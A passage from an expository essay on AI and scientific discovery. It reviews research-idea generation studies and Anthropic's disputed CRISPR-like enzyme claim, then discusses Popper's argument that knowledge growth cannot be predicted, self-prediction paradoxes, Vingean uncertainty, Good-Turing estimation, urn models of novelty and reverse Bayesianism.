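The scores clearly predict where research is going to some extent. They are much worse at predicting new combinations, where 0.6 is only slightly better than chance. However, the test can't fairly judge ideas that people are unlikely to propose, which are the ones Artiles and colleagues most want to find. Such an idea could be good and still not appear in the next year's papers. If it does appear, that suggests somebody was able to think of it after all.

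The human ratings are also weak evidence. Ten people with postgraduate training each rated one idea from each of four methods. Ideas from the new method and from Claude, Anthropic's language model, tied at 4.03, while random combinations scored 3.75 and Google's Gemini 3.68. Claude wrote up the proposals for all the methods, which may have made even random combinations sound reasonable. The new method's main advantage was variety. Its 300 ideas were equivalent to about 225 completely different ones, compared with 57 when Claude chose each combination separately, but 198 when Claude chose all 300 together.

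Artiles and colleagues disclose that two of them co-founded Tiptree, the company that funded the research and sells tools for finding research ideas. They also acknowledge that their method can only recombine concepts already in the literature. It might therefore help find combinations that people have overlooked, but not an unknown unknown that requires a new concept.

### Agents on open-ended research

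A promising idea still has to be turned into sound research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents unpublished research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, and could use tools and carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. They did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results for both papers. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

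Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, and newer models may do better. But the test shows that an agent can run experiments competently without producing research that specialists accept. People also chose the research questions beforehand.

### Anthropic's enzyme claim

Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in a search for new enzymes. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, the company said Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes, and researchers first noticed it as an odd repeating pattern in DNA.

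The scientists asked Claude to search public databases for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They gave it five known examples but did not publish the exact prompts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, examining more than 200,000 of the enzymes, selecting about 3,500 candidates and narrowing these to 20.

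One agent noticed a series of repeats beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that the agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. The enzyme was already known, so Anthropic's claim concerns the repeats and a partner gene beside them.

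In the company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why this might matter. Ordinary software for searching DNA databases sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses any oddity outside those features. A human expert might spot one but can't read billions of sequences. KEKADA had the same limitation as this software. If Yoon and colleagues' account of the transcripts is right, Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly, without being told to look for them.

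Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his group had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had not published this work, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude while using it for writing and other tasks. The New York Times reviewed messages and other records that seem to confirm how extensively he used Claude. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he and others had learned about the systems from Mestre.

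Mestre suggested that Anthropic might have trained later models on his conversations. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre said he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He now thinks it more likely that the search involved more human knowledge and direction than the company's description suggests. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished research.

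Other biologists questioned how independent and how important the finding was. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks AI is good at searching for a needle in a haystack but less good at making an "imaginative breakthrough". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary. Anthropic's laboratory work and its analysis of existing data suggest that the repeats produce separate short RNAs, but nobody knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more positive about the method, saying it is a real shift for an AI to receive a broad direction and judge for itself what is interesting.

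The finding may have been an unknown unknown for Anthropic's scientists, but it was not one for Mestre's group. Even if Claude reached it independently, this would be a multiple discovery, like those Merton collected. An agent can't rule out a multiple discovery by searching the literature, because other researchers may have unpublished work. Outside researchers could learn more about Claude's part in the discovery if Anthropic released the prompts and full transcripts.

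Of these cases, AutoDiscovery comes closest to finding an important question that nobody had posed, but it does not succeed. It has probably tested many relationships that nobody had asked about, since any large dataset contains plenty of them. But people chose the variables, and nobody has shown that any of the results opened a new line of research. A convincing case would need a record of what people asked the system to do, evidence that specialists had not already thought of the question, and later work showing that it was worth asking. That later work could take years, so the lack of a clear case so far is only weak evidence that AI systems can't find such questions.

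### AI use and the range of research

AI could also affect which questions scientists ask, even if people still choose them. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI methods, and checked its classifications against those of experts.

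Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. They also became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other research, and scientists working on related papers engaged with one another 22% less.

AI may not have caused the individual advantages, because able or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools. The same problem complicates the comparison of Howard Hughes investigators with NIH grantees. Many of the papers also used older kinds of machine learning, so the study provides little evidence about agents that choose their own hypotheses.

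Hao and colleagues attribute the narrower range to AI's need for data, which draws researchers towards subjects that already have plenty. The repeats Claude found show that a database can contain things that the people who collected the data did not set out to study. But if Hao and colleagues are right, wider use of AI may leave even fewer people working on subjects for which nobody has yet thought to collect data.

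## Whether future knowledge can be predicted

A funder who wants to collect data on neglected subjects has to guess which of them will matter. The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that nobody can use scientific methods to predict how knowledge will grow. He thought the obstacle was logical. If he was right, greater intelligence would not remove it.

### Popper's argument

Popper gave the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against theories that claim to find laws of historical development and use them to predict the future. Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism was one of his main targets. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out Popper's summary in five steps:

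1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism has the wrong aim.

The first two steps are premises, and each later step is supposed to follow from the ones before it. McDonough illustrates the move to step 3 with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus relied on the science of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and managing land.

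Most of the argument depends on the second premise, which Popper thought "convincing in itself". He supported it with a single sentence that writers quote in two forms. In McDonough's version, we cannot "know today" what we shall only know tomorrow. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the same preface, has "anticipate today" instead. McDonough's version is true by definition, because anything we knew today would not be something we learn only tomorrow. The sentence could be false with "anticipate", since people often anticipate things they don't yet know. For example, a doctor may correctly expect a biopsy to show cancer before knowing the result.

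Popper accepted some predictions about society, such as an economic theory's prediction of what would happen under stated conditions. He applied his argument to historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge might affect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Astronomers can make unconditional prophecies about eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats the same motions. Popper thought human societies were neither isolated nor repetitive. He also warned that a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change.

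That warning creates a small problem for Popper's own argument. Step 3 holds only if new knowledge continues to influence history, and the main evidence that it will is that it has done so until now. Popper therefore had to extend a trend himself, although a very safe one.

### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. The man describes the rim, spokes and hub, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the future.

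A full description of a new idea contains the idea, so nobody can give one in advance. This applies to every unknown unknown, which is by definition a possibility that the forecaster has not conceived. But even without the idea of a wheel, MacIntyre's character could have made the vaguer prediction that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads within ten years.

People can also describe an invention without knowing how to make it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the example of television, which some people predicted at the beginning of the twentieth century without understanding how to build a set. The Stone Age character may have had the idea of the wheel, but he still had to find a way to shape one and fix it to an axle.

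In science, the missing part is often evidence. Astronomers knew that Uranus did not move as Newton's laws implied. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently concluded that an unseen planet could explain the difference, and each calculated where it would have to be. Johann Galle looked there from the Berlin observatory and found Neptune. Adams and Le Verrier had predicted the content of the discovery in detail. They had good grounds for believing in the planet before Galle looked, but an error in their assumptions could still have misled them. Popper's sentence with "know" allows for such a case, while the sentence with "anticipate" seems not to.

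### From "not known now" to "unpredictable"

Mises Wire argues that Popper's second premise depends on a definition. The new knowledge of 2050, for example, is whatever people will know then but don't know now. By definition, nobody knows any of it yet, but this doesn't show how much of it there will be or stop anyone from predicting things about it. Mises Wire compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students don't know the answer to.

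The criticism is correct, but it is compatible with much of what Popper believed. Mises Wire expects that things nobody knows now will influence history, and denies only that Popper proved this by logic. Discoveries such as X-rays are good evidence that surprises will continue. They support a forecast of how often people will be surprised, but they do not prove that people cannot predict anything.

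One can predict that a question will be answered without knowing the answer, and clinical trials are the clearest example. A company that tests a drug on 2,000 patients for a year may be almost certain that it will know by next December whether the drug works, though it doesn't yet know the answer. It can still assign a probability to each answer, such as 30% to yes, and check such probabilities against the results of many trials.

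The table therefore separates five things someone might try to predict about a discovery. Its cases come from the history of science and industry described earlier.

| What someone tries to predict | Case | What people could foresee | What they could not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The content of a discovery | Microwave radiation from the early universe | Gamow predicted it from theory | That two people who had not heard of his prediction would detect it |
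| Whether someone will solve a problem | A cheap catalyst for ammonia | BASF had reason to think one existed | That an iron ore from Sweden would lead to it |
| When an answer will come | Pfizer's trial of sildenafil for angina | Roughly when the trial would end | That a side effect would matter more than the answer |
| What kind of method will work | Separating uranium for the atomic bomb | That one of several methods would probably work | Which one |
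| What effects a discovery will have | Teflon | That it would be expensive to make | That builders of the atomic bomb would need it for gaskets |

Predicting content requires a theory that already implies it, as Gamow's did. The other four kinds of prediction can sometimes be made without one. Effects are often the hardest to predict, because they depend on other people's later discoveries and needs. Roy Plunkett could not have predicted the effects of his polymer even with the finished material in front of him.

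Malthus could have avoided his mistake by expecting farmers to get much more food from the same land, even without foreseeing modern fertilisers or any other particular invention. Whether he had good grounds to expect this around 1800 is a question for historical evidence rather than logic.

Step 3 goes too far for a similar reason. Mises Wire points out that even if nobody can foresee every important development, somebody might still foresee a few. A defender of Popper could reply that an unforeseen discovery might upset any particular forecast. But that possibility makes a forecast uncertain rather than impossible, and some forecasts are much easier to upset than others.

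Masrani, in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, makes a related complaint about people who use Popper to dismiss all predictions about human beings. He contrasts two forecasts by Javier Milei, the economist who became president of Argentina in 2023. One was an undated forecast that technological progress would lead to an economic "singularity". The other gave figures for inflation if Argentina lifted its currency controls. The second is conditional and specific, so events could prove it wrong. A forecast about research can also be conditional and specific, such as "if this laboratory gets the money, it will determine the protein's structure within three years".

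Masrani also argues that predictions about people cannot all be wrong. If the prediction "my landlord will be upset" had to be false, he could reverse it, and the reversed prediction would be true. The argument is sound for any question with two possible answers, but it doesn't show that predictions can do better than a coin toss, which would also be right about half the time.

### Whether a predictor can predict itself

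Popper knew that the sentence supporting his second premise was not a proof. He claimed to have a more formal proof, which he began to develop in two 1950 articles and published at length in *The Open Universe* (1982). Its conclusion is that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict all "its own future results". He then extended this conclusion from individuals to whole societies.

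A simple case makes the claim plausible. Suppose a computer needs an hour to solve a problem, and after ten minutes someone asks it to predict the answer. If it can do so fully by a reliable method, then, as with the wheel, it has already solved the problem and didn't need the hour.

The computer could still predict a lot about its answer. Suppose it has to multiply 487 by 629 using long multiplication. Before it starts, it can work out that it will need nine multiplications of single digits. Since 400 × 600 is 240,000 and 500 × 700 is 350,000, the answer must lie between those numbers. Since 7 × 9 is 63, the last digit must be 3. (The answer is 306,323.) So a predictor can work out when it will finish, what method it will use and part of the result without knowing the rest.

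Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, summarise the three arguments in Popper's 1950 articles. The first is that a physical predictor can't fully describe its own describing. The second is that it can't contain enough information about itself to predict accurately. The third uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper suggested that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a question of this kind about its own information.

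Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a predictor that responds to mathematical questions with an error message, which it could easily predict. This seems a fair objection to Popper's attempt to derive a limit on predicting physical events, but it would not help anyone who wanted a machine to do mathematics.

In *The Open Universe*, a 1983 review in the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. This leaves room for probabilistic predictions. An experienced mathematician can't be certain whether she will solve a problem this year, but she may be quite good at estimating her chances.

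### Predictions that defeat themselves

Rummens and Cuypers prefer a different argument, which other philosophers developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In it, one system has to predict whether another will choose 0 or 1, and must reveal its prediction before the choice. The second system always chooses the opposite of what the first predicts, so the prediction cannot be correct.

Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, describes a machine with a red lamp and a blue lamp that will light one of them at noon. A predictor must press a button at 11:59 if it expects blue, and leave the button alone if it expects red. A simple circuit lights the red lamp if the predictor has pressed the button and the blue lamp if it has not. The predictor therefore cannot give the right answer, even if it knows everything about the circuit.

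This setup is deterministic. If the predictor never presses the button, it can know for certain that the blue lamp will light, but it can't signal this without changing what happens.

The argument shows that no predictor can foretell every event if it has to announce its predictions. It has limited bearing on discoveries, because forecasts don't change natural facts such as whether irradiated uranium contains barium. But forecasts can affect who looks for barium and when, since researchers may abandon a project that everyone expects to fail or hurry into one that looks promising. McDonough makes a similar point about Marx, who published his predictions and so gave capitalists a chance to prevent the revolution.

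### A smarter observer from outside

Popper's premise concerns what "we" can know about our own future knowledge. A different observer might already know what we will find out. A chemistry teacher can confidently predict what her pupils will discover in this afternoon's experiment. A traveller from a country with carts could have told Stone Age people that they would one day have the wheel, without having to invent it. Neither case contradicts Popper, because the observer already has the knowledge that the pupils or the Stone Age people will gain.

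Rummens and Cuypers imagine an observer outside the universe who knows its complete initial state and all its laws. If the universe is deterministic, this observer could predict everything in it, because nobody inside could learn of the predictions and defy them. An observer inside the universe could not predict everything, however powerful its computer.

Takács sides with the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, who thinks that standing outside doesn't help. Gijsbers compares the problem to Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In simplified form, the argument goes like this:

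1. Suppose a program called H can predict whether any program will print 0 or 1.
2. Write another program, D, that runs H on D's own code and prints the opposite of what H predicts.
3. If H predicts 0, D prints 1. If H predicts 1, D prints 0.

So H is either wrong about D or never gives an answer. This is true even if H's prediction is never revealed, because D contains its own copy of H. Running H on a computer outside the universe as well would make no difference.

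The argument works only if the observed system can run the same prediction procedure as the observer. Programs can copy one another, but people cannot do a far more powerful machine's calculations in their heads. The argument therefore rules out an observer who can predict everything, but it does not rule out one who can predict a good deal about slower and less capable minds.

A clever observer inside the universe would also face a practical limit. Maynard Smith recounts another of Popper's arguments, that a tiny difference in starting conditions can lead to a very large difference later, so no finite accuracy of measurement is enough for every prediction. The weather is a standard example. Even so, it is sometimes far easier to predict what people will find than how they will find it. If Ronald Hare was right that Fleming's plate depended on a cold spell in the summer of 1928, an observer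 who wanted to predict the plate years earlier would have had to forecast that cold spell. The observer would have needed only some biochemistry to predict that some mould makes a substance that kills bacteria.

Kruel asked how a superhuman AI would know what it might come up with. These arguments suggest that it would not fully know. It might foresee many future human discoveries, because it had already made them or could make them quickly. But it would be as unable to foresee its own discoveries as we are to foresee ours, though it might be able to estimate their number, their timing and the problems they would solve.

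### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI writer who takes the prospect of an intelligence explosion much more seriously than Kruel does, has used chess to illustrate such estimates. An ordinary player facing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, because if she always could, she could play as well as a grandmaster. But she can predict that she will lose.

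The rating system that chess players use puts numbers on this. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half.

| Rating difference | Stronger player's expected score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Suppose, generously, that the weaker player can guess each of the grandmaster's moves correctly half the time, and that the grandmaster makes 40 moves. If the guesses are independent, her chance of predicting all 40 is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Yet if the grandmaster is rated 800 points higher, she can be nearly certain that the grandmaster will win. She can predict the result without predicting the moves because a huge number of games end in a win for the grandmaster, and the grandmaster is skilled at finding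 one of them.

Someone who can't predict what a more intelligent agent will do may still be confident about where its actions will lead. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found it hard to write about characters smarter than himself.

The prediction depends on several things that are easy to overlook in chess:

- **A known goal.** If the grandmaster is teaching a child and wants the child to win, a high rating no longer predicts a victory.
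- **Evidence of skill.** The rating summarises many earlier games of the same kind.
- **A goal that is within reach.** No amount of skill can win with only a king left on the board.

Research often lacks a clear goal, skilled researchers or evidence that a solution is within reach. When BASF took over Haber's process for making ammonia, it had all three, since the reaction already worked in the laboratory, and an outsider could reasonably have predicted success. Ostwald had the same goal and great skill, but he was mistaken in thinking he had made ammonia. For many open problems, nobody knows whether a solution exists or whether anyone could reach it with present tools.

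Evidence of skill can also go out of date. In Epoch AI's test with a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 Erdős problems. Someone who judged AI systems by that result would have expected very few more solutions soon, but by late October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68.

Undirected exploration is even harder to predict in this way. When Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for interesting new enzymes, they could not have listed the results that would count as a success. They might have predicted that Claude would find something odd in a very large database, but that is a much weaker claim than predicting a win at chess, because there was no agreed way to tell whether an oddity was worth finding.

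### Forecasts compared with later research

The best way to test how well people or machines can foresee research is to record their forecasts and wait. Artiles and colleagues did something similar by using papers from before 2025 to predict which combinations of ideas would appear in papers from 2025. The ranking that favoured ordinary-looking combinations did about 36 times as well as chance overall, but only about 2.4 times as well as chance on combinations that no earlier paper had contained.

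One would expect that gap if forecasters succeed mostly by extending what researchers are already doing. The test covers one field and one year, and measures whether an idea appeared in a paper, not whether it worked.

Grant applications are also forecasts of a sort. In the NIH study by Aslan and colleagues, most publications shared at least one category with their grant, and most also had at least one that the grant lacked. The grants therefore predicted the general area of the results fairly well but their full range poorly. The reviewers who told Mario Capecchi to drop his third project made a more specific forecast, which was wrong, but one famous mistake can't show how often reviewers are right.

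People can also forecast how often surprises will happen. In the laboratories that Dunbar's group studied, 53% of results contradicted the scientists' predictions. An observer who knew this could reasonably have expected about half of the next hundred results to do so too, but could not have said which ones. Statisticians have more exact ways to estimate how much a sample has missed, but all such estimates assume that the future will resemble the past in some respect.

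Testing the foresight of language models is harder, because a model may have had access to the answer. GPT-5 appeared to have solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found published solutions. A fair test therefore needs either results that appeared after the model's training data ends or a model trained only on text from before the discovery. Publication dates are an imperfect safeguard, because preprints, conference talks and drafts can circulate for years before a paper comes out, as the manuscript that Mestre shared with Claude did.

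The form of a question can also give away part of the answer. Suppose a tester asks in 1938 whether irradiated uranium produces radium or barium. A chemist who guesses at random has a 50% chance of being right, and the mention of barium would have suggested a possibility that most chemists had not considered. Hahn and Strassmann had no such list. An open question such as "What will you find?" would be closer to their situation, but the answers would be much harder to mark, and very few people in 1938 would have scored any points.

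## Methods for planning with unknown possibilities

A funder who can't say what researchers will find still has to decide what to pay for. The standard method is to calculate the expected value of each choice by listing its possible outcomes, multiplying each outcome's probability by its value, and adding up the results. If Popper was right about future knowledge, nobody can list all the outcomes when discoveries are involved. When an agent's list of possibilities is incomplete, economists and philosophers call the condition unawareness.

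Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical study of such cases, use the example of a conservationist in Australia who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or go on uprooting the plants by hand. Suppose she gives the moth a 70% chance of working, and values success at 100, failure at −10 and more uprooting at 0. Releasing the moth then has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−10) = 67, so she releases it. But she has not considered that the moth might eat native plants as well. (Australians did release a moth against prickly pear in the 1920s, and it worked. Some of the country's other attempts to control pests with imported species ended badly.)

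### The "something else" entry

The obvious repair is to add a line to the list for "something else". If *q* is the probability of something else and *v* is its average value, the expected value of releasing the moth becomes

(1 − *q*) × 67 + *q* × *v*

The conservationist may be able to estimate *q* from experience. If 3 of 20 earlier insect releases had an important effect that nobody had listed, 15% is a reasonable first guess. The expected value is then about 57 + 0.15 × *v*, and releasing the moth is better than uprooting unless *v* is below about −380.

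Estimating *v* is much harder, because the estimate can depend almost entirely on the most extreme surprise, which may not be in the record. Suppose the three earlier surprises did damage worth 5, 20 and 2,000. Their average is 675, which would rule out releasing the moth. If the worst one had not happened yet, the average would be 12.5, and she would release it. One extreme case hardly changes a probability estimate, which only requires counting surprises.

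Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that anyone can conceive of all the other ways the world might be, and so doubt that anyone can assign a probability to an entry that covers them all. They accept a narrower entry that covers only what the agent suspects she has left out. People already use such entries, as when a cyclist allows for "some unusual road incident" without thinking of a flock of swooping magpies.

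The narrower entry can explain choices that otherwise look inconsistent. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might favour it under every outcome she can list and still oppose it overall. Steele and Stefánsson point out that we can then infer from her preferences that she considers "something else" bad enough to outweigh the rest. This inference shows how pessimistic she is, but not whether her pessimism is justified.

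### The Good–Turing estimate

Statisticians have a more careful way to estimate the probability of something new. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed it during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. The estimate is

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

where *N* is the number of observations so far and *n*₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

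Suppose a drug company has 200 reports of unexpected side effects, and 30 kinds of side effect appear in only one report each. The chance that the next report describes a new kind is about 30/200, or 15%.

To see why this works, take one side effect that has probability *p* of being the subject of any given report. The chance that it is missing from the first *N* − 1 reports and then turns up in the next is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). The chance that it appears exactly once in *N* reports is *N* times as large, because the single appearance could come at any of *N* positions. The same is true of every other side effect. Adding them all up, the expected number of kinds seen once is *N* times the chance that the last report was of a new kind. Dividing the observed number by *N* therefore estimates that chance. (Strictly, this is the chance for the 200th report and not the 201st, but the difference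 is tiny.)

The company doesn't need to know how many side effects exist or how common each one is. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) makes this point about the Good–Toulmin estimator, a more general formula that gives the Good–Turing estimate for a single further observation. But the derivation assumes that the reports are independent and that the probabilities stay the same. If one newspaper article prompts fifty patients to report the same rash, those reports are not independent.

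Someone must also decide what counts as a kind. If the company starts recording rashes by body part, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise, even though the drugs have not changed.

The 15% covers both good and bad surprises. The next new side effect could be a fatal heart problem or a useful effect, like the one that led to sildenafil, first tested for angina, being sold for erectile dysfunction.

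### How far ahead the estimate reaches

The Good–Toulmin estimator predicts how many new kinds will appear in a larger batch of observations. If the new batch is *t* times the size of the old one, the prediction is

*U* = *t* × *n*₁ − *t*² × *n*₂ + *t*³ × *n*₃ − *t*⁴ × *n*₄ + …

where *n*₂ is the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. Suppose the company's 200 reports break down like this:

| Times reported | Number of kinds |
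| --- | --- |
| Once | 30 |
| Twice | 16 |
| Three times | 9 |
| Four times | 5 |
| 9, 10, 12, 15, 20 and 25 times | One each |

The formula predicts about 12 new kinds of side effect in 100 more reports (*t* = 0.5) and 18 in 200 more, since new kinds become rarer as the collection grows. For 400 more reports (*t* = 2), it predicts over 32 million. The powers of *t* shrink when *t* is below 1 but grow rapidly when it is above 1, so at *t* = 2 a single side effect with 25 reports adds 2²⁵ to the total.

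*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) finds that, for batches no larger than the original, the formula's worst-case error is within a factor of two of the best that any method could achieve. For larger batches, Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, constructed estimators that work for values of *t* up to roughly the logarithm of the number of observations. They also proved that no method can go further in general. Because this limit is logarithmic, the company would have to square its number of reports, from 200 to 40,000, to double the range of *t* that it can predict.

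### Discoveries that create new possibilities

These formulas assume that all the kinds exist from the start, even if some have not turned up yet. Discoveries break this assumption because they can create new kinds. No collection of injury records from 1890, however large, could have included an X-ray burn. A doctor who applied the Good–Turing estimate to those records could have estimated her chance of meeting a rare injury that already existed, but not one that would become possible five years later.

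The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the set of things one step away from what already exists. Each new thing leaves that set and brings others within reach, as each stepping stone does in Lehman and Stanley's account of invention. In *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013) modelled this mathematically as drawing coloured balls from an urn, where a colour not drawn before represents a novelty.

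*The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023) sets out the rules:

1. Start with a few balls, each of a different colour.
2. Draw a ball at random, then put it back with *ρ* more balls of the same colour.
3. If the colour had never come up before, also add *ν* + 1 balls, each of a colour that is new to the urn.

The table shows one possible run with three balls at the start, *ρ* = 2 and *ν* = 1.

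| Draw | Colour drawn | Balls in the urn afterwards | Chance that the next colour is a novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | A, B, C | 3 in 3 |
| 1 | A (novelty) | 3 A, B, C, D, E | 4 in 7 |
| 2 | A | 5 A, B, C, D, E | 4 in 9 |
| 3 | D (novelty) | 5 A, 3 D, B, C, E, F, G | 5 in 13 |

Nobody could have drawn D first, because it entered the urn only after A came up.

Novelties become rarer in this urn but never run out. After a large number of draws *n*, the urn contains about 2*n* balls. About *D* of them have colours that have not yet been drawn, where *D* is the number of colours drawn so far, because each novelty removes one colour from the undrawn set and adds two. The chance of a novelty is therefore about *D*/(2*n*), so *D* grows in proportion to the square root of *n*. Four times as many draws produce about twice as many colours. More generally, *D* grows in proportion to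 *n*^(*ν*/*ρ*) when *ν* is smaller than *ρ*.

*Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares this with an older urn, devised by Fred Hoppe, in which new colours keep appearing but the appearance of one does not make another new one more likely. The number of colours in Hoppe's urn grows only logarithmically, so going from 1,000 draws to 10,000 adds about as many new colours as going from 100 to 1,000.

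The Good–Turing estimate is inaccurate for the urn of Tria and colleagues. With *ρ* = 2 and *ν* = 1, about a quarter of the colours drawn so far will have come up exactly once in the long run, so the estimate is *D*/(4*n*), half the true chance of a novelty. The estimate assumes independent draws with fixed probabilities, but each draw changes the urn.

The urn model shows that people could forecast the rate of novelties without knowing what they will be, provided the process that generates them is regular. That regularity is plausible for everyday novelties recorded online, such as the first time someone listens to a song. Major discoveries are less uniform. Fission opened far more possibilities than most findings in chemistry did, whereas every novelty in the urn adds the same number of colours. The balls are also all equally valuable, so the model can't be used to estimate the value of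 "something else".

### Reverse Bayesianism

When someone thinks of a new possibility, she has to fit it in among the old ones. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't do this, because it uses evidence to move probability only among the possibilities already on her list.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 that they call "reverse Bayesianism". When someone rules out a possibility by ordinary updating, the relative odds of the remaining ones stay the same. Karni and Vierø apply the same idea to adding a possibility. If *A* and *B* were both on the old list and can't both be true, then

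*P*₁(*A*) / *P*₁(*B*) = *P*₀(*A*) / *P*₀(*B*)

where *P*₀ is the probability before the new possibility occurred to her and *P*₁ is the probability afterwards.

Suppose a chemist in 1938 is wondering what irradiated uranium has produced. The numbers are invented.

| Explanation | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radium | 60% | 45% |
| Another heavy element | 30% | 22.5% |
| A mistake in the chemistry | 10% | 7.5% |
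| The nucleus has split | Not considered | 25% |

Once the chemist thinks of a split nucleus, she gives that possibility 25% and multiplies each of the other probabilities by 0.75, so radium is still twice as likely as another heavy element. The rule does not determine the 25%, so she has to find that number some other way. She can then update as usual, counting the product's resemblance to barium as evidence for a split nucleus.

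The rule works well when the new possibility doesn't affect the comparison between the old ones. In the urn above, drawing D for the first time leaves five A balls and one B ball, so the odds of A against B don't change. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the rule to a similar case, in which someone sampling objects comes across a new one.

But a new possibility often does change how the old ones compare. Steele and Stefánsson discuss an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and a lion a 50% chance each. Then you become aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead, and you give Stonehenge a 10% chance of landing face up.

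| | Before | Reverse Bayesianism | Correct for a fair coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Lion | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Stonehenge | Not considered | 10% | 10% |

Reverse Bayesianism takes probability from heads, although nothing you have learned makes the coin less fair. The whole 10% should come from the lion.

Steele and Stefánsson give a more important example from physics. Before Einstein, physicists could compare the hypotheses that the measured speed of light does or does not depend on the observer's motion. Special relativity was a new possibility that gave them a reason to favour one of those hypotheses over the other. Someone could save the rule by dividing the change into two steps, a pure gain in awareness that leaves the odds between the old hypotheses unchanged, and then separate learning that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial,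 because nothing happens between the two steps that would explain the learning. Their objection seems right, since a new scientific theory is often valuable because it changes how people judge the old ones. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), a formal treatment of the subject, also accepts that becoming aware of something is often informative in itself.

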